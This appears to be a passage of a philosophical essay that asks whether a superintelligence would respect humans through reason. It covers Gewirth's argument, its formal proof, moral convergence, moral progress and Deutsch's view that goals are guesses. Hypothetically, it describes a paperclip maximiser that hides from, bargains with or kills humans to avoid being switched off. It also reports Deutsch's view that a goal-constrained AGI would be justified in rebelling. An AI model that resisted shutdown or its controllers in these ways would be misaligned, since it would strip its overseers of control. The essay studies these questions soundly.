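Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, formalised the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. They published a stronger version the next year. An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

A check like this shows that a conclusion follows from its axioms, the statements assumed without proof, but not that the axioms are true. Isabelle would accept a proof that a trout can fly if its axioms were "all fish can fly" and "a trout is a fish". In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) use Gewirth's theory to show that computers can handle complicated ethical arguments, and they state that they don't aim to defend it.

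Gewirth supplied some of the axioms himself. One is that an agent's purposes are good for it, and another is that whatever it needs for a good purpose is also good for it. These weren't enough, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others.

They made being an agent an essential property, which means that anyone who is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view.

They also added an axiom that necessary goods create obligations. In simplified notation, where O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ, it is

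if φ is possible, then O(φ | φ is necessarily good for a)

for any agent a. "Necessarily good" here means good almost by definition, as freedom and well-being are supposed to be for any agent.

A third addition is the principle that "ought" implies "ought to be able". If I ought to meet you at noon, then I ought to be able to, so other people ought not to lock me in my house.

Finally, they assumed that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is no longer possible.

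Given these, the proof runs as follows. Albert acts for a purpose, so he needs freedom and well-being, and they are necessarily good for him. He therefore ought to have them. This means it ought to be possible for him to have them, so everyone ought to refrain from interfering. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere, so Albert has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

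Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalization in Isabelle treats the disputed step from needing something to having a right to it as an axiom, which states that necessary goods create obligations. They call this the weakest premise they could find that would make the argument work. Anyone who rejected Gewirth's original step will reject the axiom too, but the formalization is still useful because critics can see exactly which statement they have to deny.

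Other additions are open to doubt. If a boxer ought to land a punch in order to win, perhaps he ought to be able to land it, but his opponent has no duty to stand still. The interference axiom applies in both directions, so it implies that if an earthquake made it impossible for Albert to survive, some individual had interfered with him. The proof uses this equivalence to replace "Albert's well-being is possible" with "nobody interferes with it".

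Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used software to check that the axioms don't contradict one another. It found an imaginary situation in which all the axioms hold. That situation contains only one individual, which is enough to show consistency, but it includes nobody else whom that individual could wrong.

Checking the logic by computer therefore does little to give Kornai the reliability he wanted. Suppose a philosopher is 90% confident in each of the four added axioms and treats them as independent. Her confidence that all four are true should be

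0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Most critics would give the axiom about obligations far less than 90%, and Kornai's target was one error in 10⁶⁴.

### "I have a right" and "everyone has a right"

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described their 2018 theorem as showing that every agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being. The formula they proved is weaker:

for every point of view C, it is true from C that if C's owner is an agent, then C's owner has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

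The 2018 theorem guarantees only that each agent can truly say "I have a right". The sentence "I am here" is similar, since it is true whenever anyone says it but gives the speaker no information about where anyone else is. A superintelligence could accept the theorem from its own point of view without learning whether the man in the hut has rights.

The later version closes this gap. Its commented source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, contains the old theorem, now labelled "weak", and a strong one:

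from every point of view, every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

The file also gives an example with two agents, X and Y, who each regard themselves as agents. Step 13 requires Y to accept that X has the right, and that nobody, including Y, ought to interfere with X.

The strong theorem needs no new axioms because the old ones already applied to every individual from every point of view. Their "ought" also isn't relative to any particular agent, since the function that determines what is obligatory in the formal system doesn't take an agent as an input. So if Albert's well-being is necessarily good for Albert, it simply ought to exist, and Brenda has to take that into account.

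An egoist would object to this, since she thinks Albert's well-being gives a reason only to Albert. If the axiom were only that Albert ought, from his own standpoint, to pursue what is necessarily good for him, the proof as written would not establish that Brenda ought to leave him alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the step from "I" to everyone uses only logic, which is true given their axioms, but those axioms already include an impartial point of view.

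### Whether a machine would see humans as agents

Even a perfect proof would not resolve the three difficulties that Kornai raised in 2014. The first is that a superintelligence might accept that all agents have rights but deny that humans are agents. People have often excused cruelty to their enemies by calling them subhuman. Kornai mentions the myth that goldfish remember only the last three seconds, which makes it easy to treat them as little machines. A superintelligence that could predict everything a person would do next week might think of that person in much the same way.

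The formal proof has a corollary about recognising other agents, but it doesn't answer the question. Under the corollary, if the man is an agent from his own point of view, he is also an agent from the superintelligence's. This means only that agency doesn't vary with the observer. It doesn't help the superintelligence find out whether the man is an agent, just as knowing that primality doesn't vary with the observer doesn't help anyone find out whether a large number is prime.

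Kornai proposed three responses. Humans could treat one another better, since it is unclear why a higher intelligence should think well of a species that lets its own members starve. Engineers could build the ability to recognise agents so deeply into an AI that nobody could remove it. He compared this to the brains of monkeys, where about 13% of one region involved in movement seems to respond to the actions of others. Or someone could prove that every agent ought to give itself this ability, though he admitted he didn't know how such a proof would begin. If engineers have to build the ability in, the good behaviour no longer comes from reasoning alone.

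Beyleveld argues that Albert can never be certain that anyone else is an agent, but that as a precaution he should treat beings that behave like agents as if they were. This precaution also gives some protection to beings who fall short of agency. Gewirth had said that such beings have rights in proportion to how close they come to agency, a view Beyleveld considers mistaken.

For most adults, I think this is the least serious of Kornai's difficulties. Humans make plans, revise them and complain when someone spoils them, and a superintelligence would probably have to understand their purposes to predict their behaviour. Kornai adds that beings powerful enough to demand their rights will be recognised. But the man asleep in his hut isn't demanding anything, and the powerless need the protection most.

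### Living with a contradiction

Kornai's second difficulty is that a machine might understand the proof and ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily" with his old belief. Kornai notes that people often do this too, as when they say "I know I shouldn't, but" and eat a slice of cheesecake.

Kornai finds some hope in Søren Kierkegaard and Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that a person at odds with himself falls into despair. But we have no particular reason to expect a machine to despair. A contradiction might still harm it in practice, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, and a reasoner that believed everything would be useless. But engineers already know how to prevent this, and Kornai cites work from the 1970s on systems that keep running on inconsistent data. A superintelligence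 could keep its conflicting moral beliefs separate from the part of it that designs factories.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, return to the question of whether reasoning can overrule an agent's drives, which they call "Hume's problem". A person can't commit suicide by holding his breath, they note, because an older part of the brain takes over. Yet people volunteer for dangerous missions on principle. An AI might combine a system that proves theorems with another that learns to pursue goals, and its builders would have to decide which one controls the other. Kornai and colleagues don't think the answer is obvious, so they propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems.

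This research plan is sensible, though they admit that much of it has yet to be carried out. It is also a significant concession, because if the Principle of Generic Consistency governs a machine's behaviour only when engineers have put its reasoning in charge, the proof by itself doesn't make the machine safe.

### Which logic a machine would use

A proof still depends on its logic, and a superintelligence might use a different one. Kornai hopes for a further theorem showing that any system of reasoning that outperforms one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove the principle. Machines that rejected it would then reason less well, and better reasoners would restrain them, much as more capable people sometimes restrain less capable ones. Kornai's example is Attila the Hun, who probably couldn't have followed Gewirth's argument but whom more powerful intelligences could have stopped.

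Kornai calls these ideas speculative. Even if someone proved the theorem, it would only show that the best reasoners can derive the principle. A machine could derive it and still not obey it, without losing the advantages of its superior logic, because those advantages come from being able to prove more things.

### The paperclip maximiser at each step

The paperclip maximiser is a good test of where Gewirth's argument loses its grip.

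Step 1 of Gewirth's argument is that the agent acts voluntarily for a purpose. A superintelligence would certainly have a purpose, but on Wright's view of machines it would not have chosen one, and it could reject the argument at this step by truthfully saying so. Beyleveld and Kornai require less. For Beyleveld, an agent only has to feel that it causes what it does, and Kornai thinks that a machine whose next step isn't fully determined would qualify.

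In his lecture slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) suggests that an AI comes under the principle once it declares that it can reason and set its own goals. He adds that developers generally train today's language models not to say this. If a declaration were necessary, the maximiser could avoid the principle by keeping quiet. But Gewirth thought no declaration was needed. In a passage that Toddington quotes, he says that every agent makes the relevant judgements "implicitly". Suppose, then, that the maximiser passes step 1.

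It accepts step 2 easily, because "good" means only that it is motivated to make paperclips.

The paperclip maximiser mostly accepts step 3 as well. It needs power, working hardware and control over what it does, much as instrumental convergence would predict. But its goal is that paperclips exist, whoever makes them. If a second maximiser could do the work equally well, the first could let itself be melted down and turned into a few more paperclips.

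At step 4, it can therefore call its freedom and well-being necessary goods as long as they lead to more paperclips. This is enough for Beyleveld, who doesn't require it to value its agency for its own sake.

A paperclip maximizer can stop at step 5 without contradiction. It needs humans not to switch it off, so it will hide from them, bargain with them or kill them, but it doesn't have to think that switching it off would wrong it. If it says that nobody should interfere with it, it means that interference would lead to fewer paperclips. In terms of the formal proof, it denies that necessary goods create obligations, and nothing it has accepted so far forces it to agree that they do.

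Suppose it claims a right anyway. If it means only that interference would be bad for its own goal, it can agree that humans make the same kind of claim about their goals, and stop before step 9. If it means that others owe it something because it is an agent, it can't deny the same to the man in the hut without contradicting itself, and has to go on to step 13. It could still kill him for his atoms, because it judges what to do by the number of paperclips, and the contradiction wouldn't reduce that number.

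## Whether better reasoners would agree about morality, and whether that would favour humans

Gewirth tried to justify morality without relying on moral facts, but a paperclip maximiser could contradict itself and lose nothing. The discovery route does rely on moral facts. People often mistake 91 for a prime number, but anyone who calculates well enough will see that it is 7 × 13. If it is just as plainly a fact that killing the man in the hut for his atoms is wrong, a superintelligence ought to see that too.

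### The argument from moral truth

The realist case for premise 3 is short.

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. The better a being reasons, the more truths it can discover, on any subject.
3. So a superintelligence would discover moral truths, including any that humans have missed.

If general reasoners have moral worth, that would be one of the truths it discovered.

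A comparison with mathematics gives the argument some support. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would be strange if it could work out truths about infinite sets but none about cruelty. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people know both mathematical and moral truths through a single general capacity. Sceptics object that moral facts can't cause anything, so they can't cause our beliefs about them. Huemer replies in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that numbers don't cause anything either, yet people know a great deal about them.

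The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as most people do, unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that Tuesday is only a name. Most people feel that something is wrong with this preference, and many realists think a good enough reasoner would notice the fault and drop the preference. A paperclip maximiser that thought hard enough might likewise notice that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

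But the man has made no mistake about the facts, and his preferences don't contradict one another. If he is irrational, then reasoning well requires the ability to recognise what is worth wanting, as well as consistency and accurate beliefs. AI companies select machines for abilities such as predicting, planning and proving, and Parfit's man could be superb at all of them. The ability to recognise what is worth wanting might develop alongside those abilities, as it perhaps did in human evolution, or it might not. Making it part of the definition of superintelligence doesn't help, because engineers might still build something just as powerful without it.

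### The escalator of reason

An older argument doesn't depend on moral truths. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compared reasoning to an escalator that people board for a short ride and then find hard to leave. People live in groups and have to defend their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they learn to give reasons that treat their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. At first these reasons need to satisfy only the group. But someone who accepts that her interests don't count for more just because they are hers will struggle to justify favouring her group just because it is hers.

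One of Singer's examples is a French inheritance law under which the state confiscated property in France when its German owner died. The revolutionary assembly abolished the law in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right. That limit looks more like bargaining between countries than a commitment to human brotherhood, but France dropped it in 1819.

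Singer expected rational, social beings "in some remote galaxy" to move towards impartiality as well, though other pressures might hold them back more than us. He didn't think they would be discovering moral truths, which he found mysterious. In the 2011 edition he wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics.

People get on Singer's escalator of reason because they have to justify themselves to others, but a superintelligence that depended on nobody might never have to. Singer also concedes that ethical egoism is consistent. He asks instead why any group of rational beings would adopt a rule that could be disastrous for all of them, but a superintelligence with no equals would have little to fear from such a disaster.

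### Abolition as evidence

Huemer thinks history shows that people discover moral truths. Two centuries ago many societies accepted slavery, and now every country forbids it. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time he wrote. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He sees these changes as a shift towards liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. He thinks the shift happened because liberalism is correct and people have gradually recognised that it is.

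The sciences developed in a similar way. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about how the world began, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree. Huemer suggests that moral progress comes from reformers who are slightly less biased and slightly more perceptive than their neighbours. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but wouldn't tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted his view, later reformers could extend it.

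The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) supplied much of Huemer's evidence on violence, also credits reason with some of the decline in violence. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, especially on tests of abstract reasoning. According to Big Think, Pinker suggests that this brought a "moral Flynn effect", in which better reasoning led people away from violence. But The New Atlantis (2013) lists reason as only one of five historical forces in the book, along with commerce, the power of the state, cosmopolitanism and "feminization". According to The New York Review of Books, Pinker also credits novels and better table manners. Even if he is right, only some of these causes would apply to a superintelligence.

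### Recognition without respect

Slaveholders knew that the people they owned could reason. Wealthy Romans paid high prices for Greek slaves who could teach their sons. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which would have been pointless if enslaved people couldn't learn. The Book of Leviticus, which Singer quotes, forbids Israelites to use one another as slaves but lets them buy foreigners and leave them to their sons. Nothing in the passage suggests that the foreigners reason less well. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks but was content for them to keep enslaving non-Greeks.

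Men's treatment of women is an even clearer case, since most men lived with women and talked to them every day. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) writes that for much of history men regarded women as people, but as people with less power whose preferences they didn't need to consider.

This history counts against any simple version of the shared-reason argument, in which recognising that someone can reason is enough to recognise that he matters. The visitor from another star might fully understand the sleeping man's abilities and still feel no more obliged to him than a Roman felt to his son's tutor.

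Defenders of the argument can read the same history as a series of errors that reasoning eventually removed. Aristotle claimed that some people were slaves by nature because they could follow reasoning but couldn't deliberate for themselves. Defenders of American slavery made similar claims about Africans. If they had thought the ability to reason was morally irrelevant, they wouldn't have needed to deny that their victims fully had it. On this reading, slaveholders accepted most of the premises for valuing all reasoners but avoided the conclusion because it would have cost them money. A less biased superintelligence might accept it at once.

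This is plausible for Aristotle but much less so for Leviticus, which contains no such excuse. The timing of abolition is also hard to reconcile with it. Hopster (2019) points out in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that people disputed the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gained strength. The campaigns succeeded only after wage labour had given employers a workable alternative. So some people had apparently seen the truth, but most of them had to wait until abolition was economically practical. This is evidence against premise 4 at least as much as against premise 3.

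The English settlement of Australia may be a closer precedent than slavery. Slaveholders wanted labour, so they needed their victims alive. Many early English settlers in Australia wanted land, and Singer writes that they regarded Aboriginal people as a kind of pest, to be hunted whenever they caused trouble. A superintelligence that could do all its own work would have more in common with the settlers.

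### Other explanations of moral progress

Huemer's best argument against his critics is that so many changes went in the same direction. Perhaps slavery stopped being profitable once economies industrialised, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if torture, empire and the exclusion of women from voting had all lost support in the same period for unrelated reasons.

Hopster answers that the reasons were connected. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments about rights, and countries copied and pressed one another. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, after a world war that had shown them all where violent racism could lead. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a case in which pressure came before conviction. The Mormon Church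 endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president reported a divine revelation that the Church should end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

This weakens Huemer's evidence considerably. He gives dates of abolition for 49 countries, but a country that followed another's example doesn't add independent evidence.

Cofnas offers a different explanation, based on self-interest and empathy. He argues that early hunter-gatherer bands overthrew the dominant males who bullied them, then set up fairly equal societies. Farming restored hierarchy, backed by armies, and oppressed people have since pushed for better treatment when they had the chance. As societies became richer and more peaceful, people also found it easier to empathise with one another. Liberalism would then be partly a return to the equality of those early bands, and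 it could have arisen without anyone discovering a moral truth.

Each of these explanations of moral progress would give humans less reason to hope that a superintelligence would value them. It might want nothing that humans could sell, so it would have no commercial reason to respect them. People could strike or riot against it, but probably to little effect. Its designers might not have given it anything like empathy. Reasoning is the only proposed cause of moral progress that it would certainly share with us, but historians have never been able to observe reasoning without the other causes also present.

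The treatment of animals comes closest to such a test, because animals can't argue, vote or strike, and their defenders can rely only on argument and sympathy. Cofnas notes that concern for animals has grown around the world. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Animals aren't general reasoners, so people could be right to treat them differently from humans. Still, many people who think factory farming is wrong keep buying its products, which suggests that argument changes opinions more easily than conduct when the victims have no power.

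MacAskill and Moorhouse also question whether the trend is progress. Modern people got their values from the history they are judging, so naturally they find that it led in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, prevailing values might be far more authoritarian, and people might now regard the move away from democracy as moral progress.

### How disagreement could last

Present agreement about morality may not last, and MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why with a comparison similar to this one. Two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by 5 degrees. After 10 metres they are less than a metre apart, but after 160 kilometres they are about 14 kilometres apart. Nearly everyone now favours health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences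 matter will both want to cure malaria. With enough technology, the first might aim to create minds in permanent bliss that prefer nothing in particular, and the second would think that future lacked most of the value it could have had.

Mathematicians can usually settle a dispute by checking a proof, but moral disputes, like the one over Gewirth's argument, are often about the axioms themselves. Two reasoners cannot run an experiment to find out whose axioms are correct. Each can make its own views more consistent and better informed, and they may still contradict each other.

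Consistency doesn't even favour kindness. In an example Hopster quotes, a man who loves dogs and condemns dogfighting also eats factory-farmed meat. He could become consistent by giving up meat or by no longer condemning dogfights. Similarly, someone who respects her neighbours and despises foreigners can become consistent by despising both. Hopster adds that societies have often narrowed their sympathies in this way.

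People usually widen their moral concern rather than narrow it if they are surer that their neighbours matter than that foreigners don't. Evolution probably supplied much of that confidence, since humans who cared for nobody would have left few descendants. Huemer replies that liberal beliefs go against the biases we would expect from evolution, such as favouring one's own group, so they look like products of reflection. That is a good reply to the claim that evolution explains all of morality. But people need a conviction they trust more than a bias in order to correct it, and evolution may have supplied that conviction too.

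A machine might start with convictions different from ours and reason from them without error. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so they may start with convictions close to ours. If so, their agreement with us would reflect what they learned from people and would be little evidence of whether reasoners in general agree.

### If there are no moral truths

If there are no moral truths, being a better moral reasoner can't mean getting closer to them. On subjectivism, the simplest alternative, an outcome is better for someone if she prefers it, or would prefer it after informed reflection. Reasoners could then agree only if they started with similar preferences or if reflection itself made their preferences more alike. Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth hoped that reflection would lead reasoners to agree, and so, in a looser way, did Singer in 1981.

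MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three possibilities under good conditions: beings with different preferences might hardly converge at all, humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or humans, aliens and AIs might all broadly converge. Many people hold the second view, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is the least likely, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle what the best future would be. Even two people who both want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which physical structures produce it and which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best. People will probably choose differently unless something outside human preferences leads them to the same answers, in which case it might lead AIs to those answers too.

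The shared-reason argument needs much less agreement than this. A superintelligence could hold any view about the best possible experience, as long as it agreed that nobody should kill people for their atoms. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore set a harder test than the argument has to pass. Humans might still agree that murder is wrong even after they stopped agreeing about what paradise would be like. The objection about starting points still applies to machines, because an agent that gave people no weight at the outset might have no reason to start giving them any.

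### Finding the right view and acting on it

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, and they think it is unlikely, whether or not there are moral truths.

If there are, they expect the correct view to seem very strange to most people, who may then ignore it. Whether knowing what is right supplies a motive is a problem for premise 4, but it also affects premise 3. If sincere moral beliefs do motivate, an agent that likes its present goals has a reason to avoid forming any. People sometimes avoid learning about charities because they fear they would feel obliged to give. A paperclip maximiser that suspected ethics might turn it against paperclips could decide never to study the subject, even if it would have been good at it.

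They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people find the correct view and then bargain with the rest. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human world, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Largely because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

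Bargains require more than one party with power. If a single superintelligence controlled everything, human interests would count only if the superintelligence itself cared about humans. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. For example, a group that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who did care gave up some of their resources.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting as if the moral views of humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, because individuals can do more good if that is true. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it isn't a reason to believe that a superintelligence will agree with us.

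### Which moralities would protect humans

Moral realism also makes premise 5 harder to defend. If moral truths don't depend on human attitudes, machines unlike us might discover them, but those truths may not suit us. If they do depend on what humans care about, they probably suit us, but a machine that cares about other things has less reason to accept them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sets out three conditions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* for relying on intelligent machines to be moral:

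1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on something else.

He thinks any of these might be true, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them being true. He tests the second, the outcome premise, by asking what AIs would do if they adopted some of the leading moral theories.

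Utilitarianism is the most dangerous of these for humans. Suppose the man in the hut has 30 good years left, and his land and atoms could instead sustain a digital mind for 1,000 equally good years. A superintelligence that counted only happiness would kill him painlessly in his sleep. Utilitarians often say that killing is wrong partly because it frightens and grieves the survivors, but a machine that replaced everyone at once would leave no survivors. The man's ability to reason wouldn't protect him either, because only his happiness counts under this theory.

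Some utilitarians reject this because they think people should make existing beings happy but have no duty to create new ones. On that view, replacing the man harms him greatly, and the new mind would have missed nothing if it had never existed. But this view would protect humans less once digital minds existed in large numbers.

John Rawls's theory offers more. He asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He thought they would choose rules that made the worst-off as well off as possible, in case they turned out to be among them. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would go for the highest average instead, since few of them would end up at the bottom. Imagine a society of 999 digital minds and one human, with two possible policies:

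- Policy A gives everyone a well-being of 50, so the average is 50.
- Policy B gives each digital mind 60 and the human 0, so the average is 999 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 59.94.

Rawls's reasoners would choose A and Harsanyi's would choose B. A superintelligence might also leave humans out of the agreement. Hendrycks observes that people who try Rawls's thought experiment rarely consider that they might be a cow. Rawls's threshold for equal worth would include most humans, so they would be safe if the superintelligence adopted that threshold along with the rest of his theory.

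Kant's and Gewirth's principles protect people directly because they are reasoners, as the shared-reason argument requires. But Hendrycks thinks a Kantian machine might let the world become one made by and for AIs, in which humans didn't live well. Gewirth's principle would require more of the machine than Kant's.

Singer thought reasoning led instead to equal consideration of everyone's interests. He argued that this is the only rational basis for ethics, and that rules such as "never take an innocent human life" have no authority apart from it. If he was right, reasoning could lead a superintelligence to reject the rule that would have saved the man in the hut. His wish to go on living would count, but someone else's strong enough desire for his land, or the combined interests of enough people, could outweigh it.

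A superintelligence might discover values that don't resemble any of these theories. *What might superintelligences value?*, the Oxford University Press blog post about Hume and Kant, describes how this could happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe completely, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might change what they wanted. People who find this reassuring assume that such a God would care about humans, an assumption the post calls "illicitly anthropocentric".

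It follows that engineers who try to build a friendly superintelligence might leave people worse off than if they hadn't tried, by producing a machine that can reason its way out of friendliness. To look after people reliably, a machine would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and relationships that can go badly. It would then be a rational agent, and if Kantians are right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. A program that traded superbly but never reflected on its purposes would not change in this way. The machine would stop being friendly only if reasoners converged on values that were indifferent to humans. The post gives little reason to think those values would be indifferent. But anyone who takes the discovery route already accepts that reasoners would converge, and so needs an argument that they wouldn't converge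 on indifference to humans.

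## Whether general reasoners correct bad goals

Deutsch thinks that even an agent that starts out giving people no weight could come to give them some. In his view, a mind's goals are guesses, like its theories of physics, and a general reasoner can find fault with any guess it makes. If he is right, the visitor from another star could arrive with no regard for the man in the hut and acquire some by thinking about what it was doing or because someone argued with it.

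### Goals as guesses

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing, criticising their guesses and keeping whatever survives, rather than by deriving it from observations. Many of Popper's followers, who call themselves critical rationalists, think moral knowledge grows in the same way. On their view, someone who guesses that fame is worth having can be mistaken and find that out, just like someone who guesses that a bridge will hold.

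In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) calls objectives "ideas like any others", which a thinker creates and improves as it goes along. In his example, a chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate but can't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. An AGI could play to win, but it could also decide mid-game to go for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play.

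Deutsch uses prehistory to link moral and scientific progress. Early humans could think as well as we can, yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing. He believes their cultures trained children to fear anything new. He told Walker that the Enlightenment changed this by establishing what Popper called "traditions of criticism", which let people challenge authority without destroying their society. If he is right, science depends on tolerating dissent, which is a moral achievement, and a society that stops tolerating it will eventually stop learning.

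An AGI would therefore be a person, and Deutsch compares creating one to raising a child. He wants people to give it full rights and a place in their culture, and to persuade it when they disagree. Even so, he told Patel that AGIs could be good or evil, as people can, and he expects some to be criminals. But in the recorded interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, the host says Deutsch believes AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do.

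Deutsch estimated in the debate with Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion. The estimate is rough, and it is weak evidence about machines because children are born with human instincts. The dangerous ones also lived among billions of people who could restrain them.

### Crippled or enslaved

Deutsch thinks anyone who tries to fix an AGI's goals will either cripple it or enslave it. In 2021, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, he imagined programmers installing code to extinguish dangerous thoughts, such as how many paperclips the machine could make today. He said that the AGI would become far less creative, that its remaining creativity would be as dangerous as before, and that it would now be morally justified in rebelling.

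The first half of this relies on his point about uranium, that nobody knows in advance which thoughts a problem will require. That is a good objection to blocking thoughts, but a programmer could leave every thought open and fix only what the machine wants. Häggström (2022) made a similar point to a reader of his blog who assumed that an "aligned" AGI, one with the goals its designers intended, couldn't think everything a human can. He answered that it could, since otherwise it wouldn't be an AGI. A vegetarian chef can think about steak in detail, and may know exactly how to cook one, without wanting to do so.

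Pinker told Deutsch he could see why an AGI would need no constraints on its knowledge, but asked why it would need none on its goals. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. In his example, a machine looking for a way to generate electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, chemical cells and sunlight. It would have needed values to make that choice, and if it couldn't change them, it would eventually have reached a dead end.

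But a machine that wanted only electricity could have chosen whichever method would produce the most, changing its mind about steam while keeping that goal. Deutsch needs a different example, in which a thinker can solve a problem only by giving up the final goal that made it a problem.

Deutsch also argues that forcing a creative mind into a single channel makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. He thinks this explains why early cultures stagnated and didn't turn the planet into paperclips. But by his own account, those cultures suppressed new ideas about everything, including tools. Other people have worked creatively without questioning the purpose of their work. The engineers who designed the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany overcame many unforeseen difficulties while prisoners died building it. In 2026, the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were pursuing a goal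 that OpenAI's staff had chosen. Deutsch could reply that a mind that never questions its purposes will eventually get stuck, but a superintelligence might do enormous harm before then.

The charge of slavery may well be right as a moral objection to building a mind with fixed goals, but that doesn't mean the mind would reject them. Pinker asked why a machine would mind being a slave unless someone had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a machine general. On that definition, people might still have to live with a machine that could cure every disease and outwit every government but didn't count as general.

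Cowen asked whether it would be acceptable for an AGI to be as enslaved to its preferences as nature has made us to ours. Deutsch said yes, though he denied that nature has enslaved us. He mentioned a monument in Oxford to people who went to the stake over a question that hardly anyone now cares about. Evolution had given them a powerful fear of fire, but they overcame it for an idea. This is strong evidence that reasoners can override their strongest drives. But Deutsch also thinks the martyrs' ideology was false, so the years of careful thought that helped them overcome an instinct had not corrected their mistaken beliefs.

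### Judging goals by other goals

Eli Tyre, who thinks that AGI will lead to human extinction by default, wrote *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a detailed answer to the critical rationalists. He agrees with them that goals are ideas stored in memory, and that an AGI would criticise and change its goals, perhaps more readily than people do because it could edit its own code. He would also find it abhorrent to lock his present values into a machine, since he expects that some of them are wrong. But he disagrees with the critical rationalists about what happens when an agent criticises a goal.

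Tyre imagines a student who plans to become a doctor but has doubts. He wonders whether he would be happier as a programmer. He hears that he could save more lives by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria. He realises that he may have chosen medicine so that his parents would love him, and he doesn't want to live that way. He also looks up what doctors earn. Each time, he judges the goal of becoming a doctor by something else he cares about.

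Now suppose someone tells him to spend his life painting things orange, because then there would be many more orange things in the world. The reasoning is valid, since he would produce more orange things by painting full-time than by working as a doctor. But it gives the student no reason to change his plans, because he doesn't care how many orange things there are.

The student can criticise his other goals too, but Tyre thinks he would again have to rely on some goal he already has. In another of Tyre's examples, Bob urges Alice to buy a Prius instead of a Hummer for the sake of future generations, and Alice says she doesn't care about them. Bob can appeal to her sense of fairness or her hatred of suffering, and he may well succeed. If she had neither, he would have nothing to appeal to. Tyre adds that the argument doesn't depend on judging acts by their results, since someone who asks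 whether always being honest is virtuous already wants to be virtuous.

If we keep asking why an agent holds a goal, we must eventually reach a goal it holds for its own sake or come back to one it has already given as a reason. A man might value his health because it lets him climb, climbing because it brings him friends, and his friends because they keep him healthy. Tyre points out that we can treat a circle like this as a single final goal. It depends on nothing outside itself, though the man's other goals may depend on it.

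### The empathy pill

Agents can end up with very different sets of goals, each of which is stable. Tyre asks us to imagine being offered a pill that would permanently remove our empathy. Most people would be horrified, because they care about others and can see that the pill would stop them caring. He guesses that many high-functioning sociopaths would likewise refuse a pill that gave them empathy.

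People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, think agents usually won't change their own fundamental goals. They call this the "Gandhi folk theorem". Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

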